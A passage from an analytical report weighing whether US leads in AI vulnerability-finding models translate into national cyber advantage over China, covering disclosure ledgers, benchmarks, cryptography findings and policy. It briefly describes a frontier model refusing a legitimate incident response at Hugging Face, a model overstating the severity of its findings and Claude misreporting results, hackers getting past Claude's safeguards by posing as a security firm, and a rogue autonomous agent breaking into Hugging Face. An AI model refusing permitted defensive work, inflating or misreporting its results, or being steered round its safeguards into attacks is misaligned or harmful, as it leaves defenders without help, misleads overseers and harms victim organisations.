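| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
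| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. That rate is high for any bug-finding method, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix. The rate also doesn't cover the 3,225 of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

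In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Its usual 90-day disclosure period had only just begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and volunteers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period has since ended for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, Anthropic would still have known of no patch for about 60% of those flaws in November. Anthropic has since removed some duplicates from its totals, so the true share may be somewhat lower, but overload now looks like the main explanation.

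The model also overstated the severity of its findings. Contractors mostly agreed with its ratings in the small April sample. But by late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and they confirmed that level for only 62%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the model's ratings with the maintainers'. Among flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

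Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, found other problems in the records after Anthropic updated them in August. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws but the detailed ledger showed only 202, and the ledger contained more withdrawn entries than fixed ones. The withdrawals made Garrity doubt the rate of confirmed findings, but they are weak evidence because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits and refiles it. The mismatch in patches is harder to explain. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details amounted to "trust us". He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models.

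### How much of this came from the model

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Epoch judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how large the advance was in finding flaws.

The main evidence for a large advance in finding flaws is timing. Epoch counted 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations in April than in the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But the organisations were also searching much harder. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding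 it in a large program without being told where to look.

The case of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, comes closer to separating the effect of the model from the effect of the spending, because the project had reportedly already run several AI scanners on its code. Mythos Preview reported five flaws there. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and saw no sign that it searched better than the earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and an unusually clean one, so this result does not cancel out the Firefox result. The two cases suggest that a better model adds most where earlier tools have not searched thoroughly. Epoch thinks the clearer gains are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which bugs matter, partly because a model that can write a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real. Garrity's later comparison of severity ratings counts against the claim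 of better judgement.

### The Chinese record

Z.ai published a disclosure ledger when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel and several Apache projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios credited the vulnerabilities to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so versions older than GLM-5.3 may have found some of them.

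Four days after the launch, the technology company Noze examined the ledger more closely in *GLM-5.3*, its analysis of the new model. Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the findings and was keeping 2,383 under embargo. It rated 1,097 critical or high. Clouditera, a Chinese security company, had submitted 56% of the total, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security firm NSFOCUS had submitted most of the rest. Noze concluded that the numbers reflect a disclosure programme with many participants rather than the output of a model. The small number of disclosures does not by itself count against Z.ai, since Anthropic also withholds details while maintainers work on a fix, but outsiders could check only about 2% of the claimed findings at launch.

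The security firm 360 has made larger claims with less evidence. Its tool Tulongfeng, which Zhou Hongyi unveiled in his June speech, had found 3,432 vulnerabilities by then. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators had confirmed 105 of them, about 3%, as high-risk. Zhou said Tulongfeng matched Mythos at finding flaws and beat it in some respects. His best examples were a five-year-old flaw in the Windows kernel, an eight-year-old one in Office and a ten-year-old one in Excel. He said Microsoft had acknowledged all three.

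Microsoft has no reason to favour a Chinese competitor of its American partners, so its acknowledgement would be good evidence that those three flaws are real. It would not show how many of the other 3,429 are real, how serious they are, or how much of the work people did rather than the AI. *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos* (Ofonagoro, 2026) noted that verification remained unclear, and CBINEWS itself concluded that such tools still had to be proven in real attacks and defence.

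Zhou explained how a weaker model could compete by likening the American approach to training one genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team. In 360's system, a group of AI agents models the likely threats, picks the riskiest parts of a program and follows data from file to file. It then builds a test environment and writes an exploit to confirm each flaw. In *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos*, 王 describes this as a deliberate decision to avoid competing on base models and to put 360's twenty years of security experience into the scaffold around the model.

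### Model against scaffold

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested how far a scaffold can go. It asked models to find one kind of flaw, in which a website hands over a record without checking that the person asking is entitled to it. Somebody who changes the number in a web address might then see another customer's file. Such flaws are hard to spot because the code contains nothing dangerous, only a missing check. Semgrep scored each system by combining precision P, the share of its reports that were real, with recall R, the share of the real flaws that it reported:

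F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A system has to do well on both to get a high score. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Opus 4.8 scored 53% inside the company's own scaffold, which lists the places where a website accepts requests and points the model at them. Without the scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 20%. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 39% with little more than a prompt, ahead of Opus models running in Anthropic's own coding tool. In these results, the scaffold mattered far more than the choice of model, which supports Zhou's strategy.

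Semgrep warned that this was one task, one set of programs and one run, and its later results support that warning. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 26.8% in August, twelve points less than in June, and that its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 23.8%. Claude Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model, scored 65.6% with a guided prompt, higher than any model had scored in June with Semgrep's scaffold. So a scaffold can make up for a weaker model, but a better model can overtake the weaker model and its scaffold within two months. An American firm could also use a scaffold with the better model.

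Neither frontier models nor bug-hunting tools help much with the hardest flaws. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tested five American and Chinese models, five times each, on the most difficult program in the company's collection, which contained 27 known flaws of this type. All five models missed the same 19 flaws, and Semgrep's own tool found two of those. The models reasoned soundly about the flaws they did find, but they tended to catch the textbook version, an unprotected file download, and to miss the same mistake in less familiar places. Semgrep deliberately chose a hard case and ran the test before Opus 5 appeared.

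In another experiment, SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* ran a small Qwen model from China's Alibaba on a laptop and reported about as many findings on two applications as Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 did. This result may overstate how much scaffolds help, because a similar number of findings may include fewer real flaws. Every total that the toolmakers publish has the same limitation.

### Why these totals cannot rank countries

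Anthropic's 37,966 candidates are not comparable with 360's 3,432 vulnerabilities or Z.ai's 2,436, so the gap of more than ten to one doesn't measure a US lead. Anthropic's number includes every possible flaw its models flagged, before anyone checked it, whereas 360 says it counts only flaws that its agents confirmed. Totals can shrink sharply as findings are checked. According to Noze, the CyberGym benchmark's search for new flaws in 60 projects produced 759 crashes. Only 35 still affected the latest versions, and those came down to nine distinct zero-days. Counting crashes instead of confirmed zero-days would make the total from that search about 84 times as large.

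Even totals of confirmed flaws can't be compared fairly without adjusting for differences such as the amount of code searched or the money spent. A team with ten times the computing budget may find more flaws with a worse model, and neglected software yields more flaws than software like curl. Totals can also overlap. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them.

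The companies choose which successes to publish, and neither government announces the flaws it keeps for its own use, so the best finds on either side may be missing from the public record. Finds are also hard to attribute to a country, because a Chinese university can add its work to a model developer's list of finds, and anyone can run an open-weight Chinese model in a Western scaffold.

A fair comparison would give American and Chinese tools the same unpublished code and budget. Independent reviewers would check every report and count the flaws each tool missed. Semgrep's benchmark comes closest, but it covers only one type of flaw in a handful of programs. In its August ranking, two American models came first and second, with scores of 65.6% and 48.0%. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came third with 36.9%, ahead of several older American models.

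## Whether a lead in models becomes a national advantage

Supporters of the claim argue that better models could benefit the United States in two ways. Trusted defenders could fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model, and the US government could learn of weaknesses before other governments do.

### The head start for defenders

Fasano and colleagues say Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale to give defenders a head start. The company expected other models to catch up, so it let trusted defenders search critical software first. Fasano and colleagues concede that comparable models "have now arrived", and name GLM-5.3. Against attackers who rely on open-weight models, the head start therefore lasted about 143 days, from early April until Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August.

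Defenders got the full benefit of finding a flaw only if

d + r + u < L,

where d is the number of days they took to find it, r the days maintainers took to repair it, u the days users took to install the repair, and L the length of the lead. With L at 143, a maintainer who used all of the 135 days that Anthropic allows before publication left eight days for everything else. Firefox did much better. Half of the fixes that Xiao and colleagues examined reached users within 19 days, which left 124 days for finding the flaw and writing the fix. But about 60% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May still had no known patch in November. The head start was worth most to companies that own their code and update users' machines automatically, and least to projects that depend on overworked volunteers.

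Missing the deadline isn't always a loss, because an attacker with an equal model still has to find the same flaw. But publishing a patch ends part of the head start early, because attackers can work back from the patch to the flaw without the best model.

Repairs to shared software such as SQLite also protect Chinese users, so the United States usually gains an edge only if Americans install patches faster or keep some flaws secret. But a patch can also change the balance if one side was relying on the flaw. When Google had SQLite repaired in July 2025, the attackers who were about to use the flaw lost the most. If Chinese state hackers hold more zero-days in common software than American agencies do, patching that software hurts China more than the United States. That is plausible because many companies and hackers supply the Chinese state, but nobody outside the two governments can count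 either stockpile. A patch may just as easily remove a flaw that the NSA was using.

### First access for the state

The strongest evidence that first access matters comes from cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. American officials therefore knew of the weaknesses before the public did, and presumably before their Chinese counterparts.

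A weakness of this kind could be worth more to a state than an ordinary bug because it takes far longer to remove. Programmers can patch a coding mistake in days, but a weakness in the underlying mathematics requires replacing the method in every system that uses it. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several more years, and even after speeding it up, they don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027.

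A government able to exploit such a weakness could read a slower rival's messages in the meantime, and might also decode old messages it had recorded. A six-month lead, though often too short for patching, could be very valuable for this kind of spying. It is unknown whether these particular weaknesses make any of this possible. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

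In public, the US government used its early knowledge for defence. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had made the discoveries, and the government called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Chinese officials could read the same announcement, and now know that there is something to find. Official statements differed on how serious the threat was, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA warned in a separate notice that day of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The NSA may have been thinking of secrets that must be kept for decades.

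The exclusivity may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third laboratory with a comparable model could probably do it too, though the companies did not make clear whether they found the same ones. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Chinese models' lag in hacking tests may also be a poor guide to their ability to find such weaknesses, because the work is mathematical and DeepSeek V4 Pro was already nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics.

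### American models in Chinese hands

Both arguments assume that rivals cannot use the American models. But in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. The hackers got into a small number of the organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few points in each attack. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards partly by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences.

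Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could check little of this account. If it is right, safeguards and regional bans did not stop a determined state customer. But the hackers had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret. They also did not have the same access as an American agency, since Anthropic noticed them in September, closed their accounts and warned the victims. Attackers who use a closed American model, unlike those who run an open-weight model on their own machines, leave a record with an American company, which can cut off their access and tell the authorities what it has seen.

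Distillation is a more lasting way to use American models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported in November 2026 that major Chinese developers had collected American models' outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude, which he took as a further sign of distillation. This is weak evidence by itself, because Claude's answers are common across the web and any developer may collect them by accident.

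McGuire nonetheless thinks the American lead is defensible, because the part of training that distillation cannot copy takes a lot of computing power. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. The model is too large for an ordinary laptop and has to run on advanced chips, almost all of which American firms make. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more dependent on American technology as it tries to keep up, and that Washington should cut Chinese developers off from American computing power. That would make it harder for them to train models and offer them to customers worldwide. He also worries that American companies will stop spending billions on new models if competitors can copy them for nothing.

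GLM-5.3 is a problem for this view because Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview by training an existing model further, so tighter limits on chips might not prevent another such jump. Copying cannot easily explain all of Z.ai's progress either. Z.ai could have queried other American models, but Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Chip controls would also do little about models that Chinese companies have already released. A criminal may struggle to find the hardware to run a model of K3's size, but a government needs only one suitable data centre.

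### The House report and the South Korean breaches

The two House committees went further than McGuire. They concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month American margin "no longer holds in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity". They cited Anthropic's and NIST's findings on GLM-5.3 as public evidence, and estimated that removing the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars of computing.

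On the public evidence, the committees' finding is right about exploit building but wrong by Barry's index. A month or two more or less of lag hardly matters to most defenders, because many repairs take longer than the whole lag. The committees may have stronger evidence that is not public, since *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they drew partly on classified briefings. But they were also arguing for their own policies, and their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

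The committees' main concern was adoption. American businesses increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough, and the committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Lauryn Williams, who writes for the think tank CSIS, likewise warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. McGuire looks at the best model each country can build, while Williams looks at what users choose, so both can be right. A hospital that cannot afford the best American model gets no protection from it, and a criminal may find a cheaper Chinese model good enough.

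The committees called a series of breaches in South Korea an early warning. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of the country's banks and other lenders. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches affected at least seven institutions and compromised the personal data of at least 68,000 people, including incomes and borrowing histories. President Lee Jae Myung said AI had made hacking easy even for people without specialised skills.

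The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool that automates the testing of networks for weaknesses. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, an American security firm, concluded that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model, in separate sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Nobody has confirmed the attacker's identity, and CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) calls the attacker unknown.

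The case suggests that a model well behind the frontier can be good enough against real organisations. It is poor evidence about the Chinese state, and it doesn't show that Chinese models have caught up. The attacker's main model wasn't the one that NIST had just judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model. South Korean rules requiring banks to keep their internal networks separate had also made it difficult for them to use outside AI services in their own defence. Regulators had been discussing an exemption since June. After the attacks, the head of the country's Financial Services Commission told parliament that banks would have to use AI to defend against AI, and admitted that the official response had been inadequate in some very basic areas.

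### When American defenders cannot use American models

American defenders have had similar trouble with American models. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI technology broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for download. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with an unnamed frontier model from a leading American developer, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The company complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own computers.

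AI agents helped Hugging Face examine more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, SC Media reported. The company advised other defenders to test a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. Running their own model avoids refusals and keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the organisation. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, quoted experts who saw the episode as proof of the value of China's open approach.

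However, the American model failed because of its safeguards, not a lack of skill, and its developer could have let a verified security team past them. Anthropic's access tiers for security professionals, which opened that October, are meant for such users, but they help only those who qualify before they need access. Much of the response also had little to do with frontier models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes replacing credentials, tightening cluster controls and making sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

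The government caused a wider interruption on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and even to Anthropic's foreign employees (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), but called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

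The interruption was evidently temporary, since by the end of July McGuire counted Claude Fable among the best models available from American firms. But American companies employ foreigners and defend networks together with allies, so a strict rule on nationality takes the model away from many of the people who would use it for defence. An official could still argue that keeping the most capable models away from rivals justified losing a few weeks, but the rule did nothing to slow Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 four days later.

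### China's vulnerability-reporting rule

Anthropic and OpenAI took their discoveries to the US government and agreed with it on what to publish. Since September 2021, China has legally required makers of software and network equipment to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rule encourages independent researchers to report too, but does not require it. It generally forbids them to publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, or to give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker.

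The ministry has expected more than the text requires. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a widely used open-source program, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly.

The rule gives the Chinese government first access to flaws whichever country has the better model. If Tulongfeng or GLM-5.3 helps a Chinese company find a flaw in its own product, the ministry should learn of it within two days, often long before a patch exists. The rule may also cover foreign companies with operations in China, in which case a flaw that an American model finds in one of their products could reach the Chinese government too.

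It is less clear what the state does with the reports. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares them with China's national cyber-response centre. The centre's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service that runs many of China's hacking operations. Microsoft had observed in 2022 that China-based groups were using more zero-days, and judged that the increase probably reflected the rule's first full year. The timing is consistent with this, but the increase could have other causes, and neither study traced a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

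The 2025 SharePoint attacks raised a similar suspicion. Microsoft gives selected security firms details of flaws shortly before it releases patches, and the attacks began a day before the patch. Microsoft later restricted what it shares with Chinese firms, without publicly establishing that any of them had leaked the details.

The rule also has drawbacks for China. Researchers may keep quiet about flaws to avoid trouble, and the ministry's database is an attractive target for foreign spies. The rule also cannot supply flaws that nobody in China has found, and a better American model would matter most for finding those.

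### What classified operations hide

Nobody outside government can tell whether an American agency exploited the cryptographic weaknesses before December, or how long it could have done so. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is secret too, so the public cannot know how many flaws found by AI models the NSA has kept secret.

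Chinese operations are just as hard to connect to models. The House report has one classified annex and one on Z.ai and the Cyberspace Force, the Chinese military's cyber branch.

Publicly known hacking operations are a biased sample. The most skilful intrusions may never be detected, and American and allied security firms publish far more about Chinese hacking than about American hacking. Chinese agencies and the firm 360 have accused the NSA of breaking into Chinese institutions, but they publish less than Western firms, and Western researchers have little means of checking their claims. A count of known attacks would therefore make China look more active than the United States even if both were equally active.

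It is harder still to find out which model an attacker used. According to Donweb's Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. The next day, CrowdStrike published its findings on the South Korean breaches. Its analysts had identified servers and other infrastructure linked to the campaign, and could see which models the attacker had used. A more careful government agency might leave evidence of the theft but no sign of whether a model had helped.
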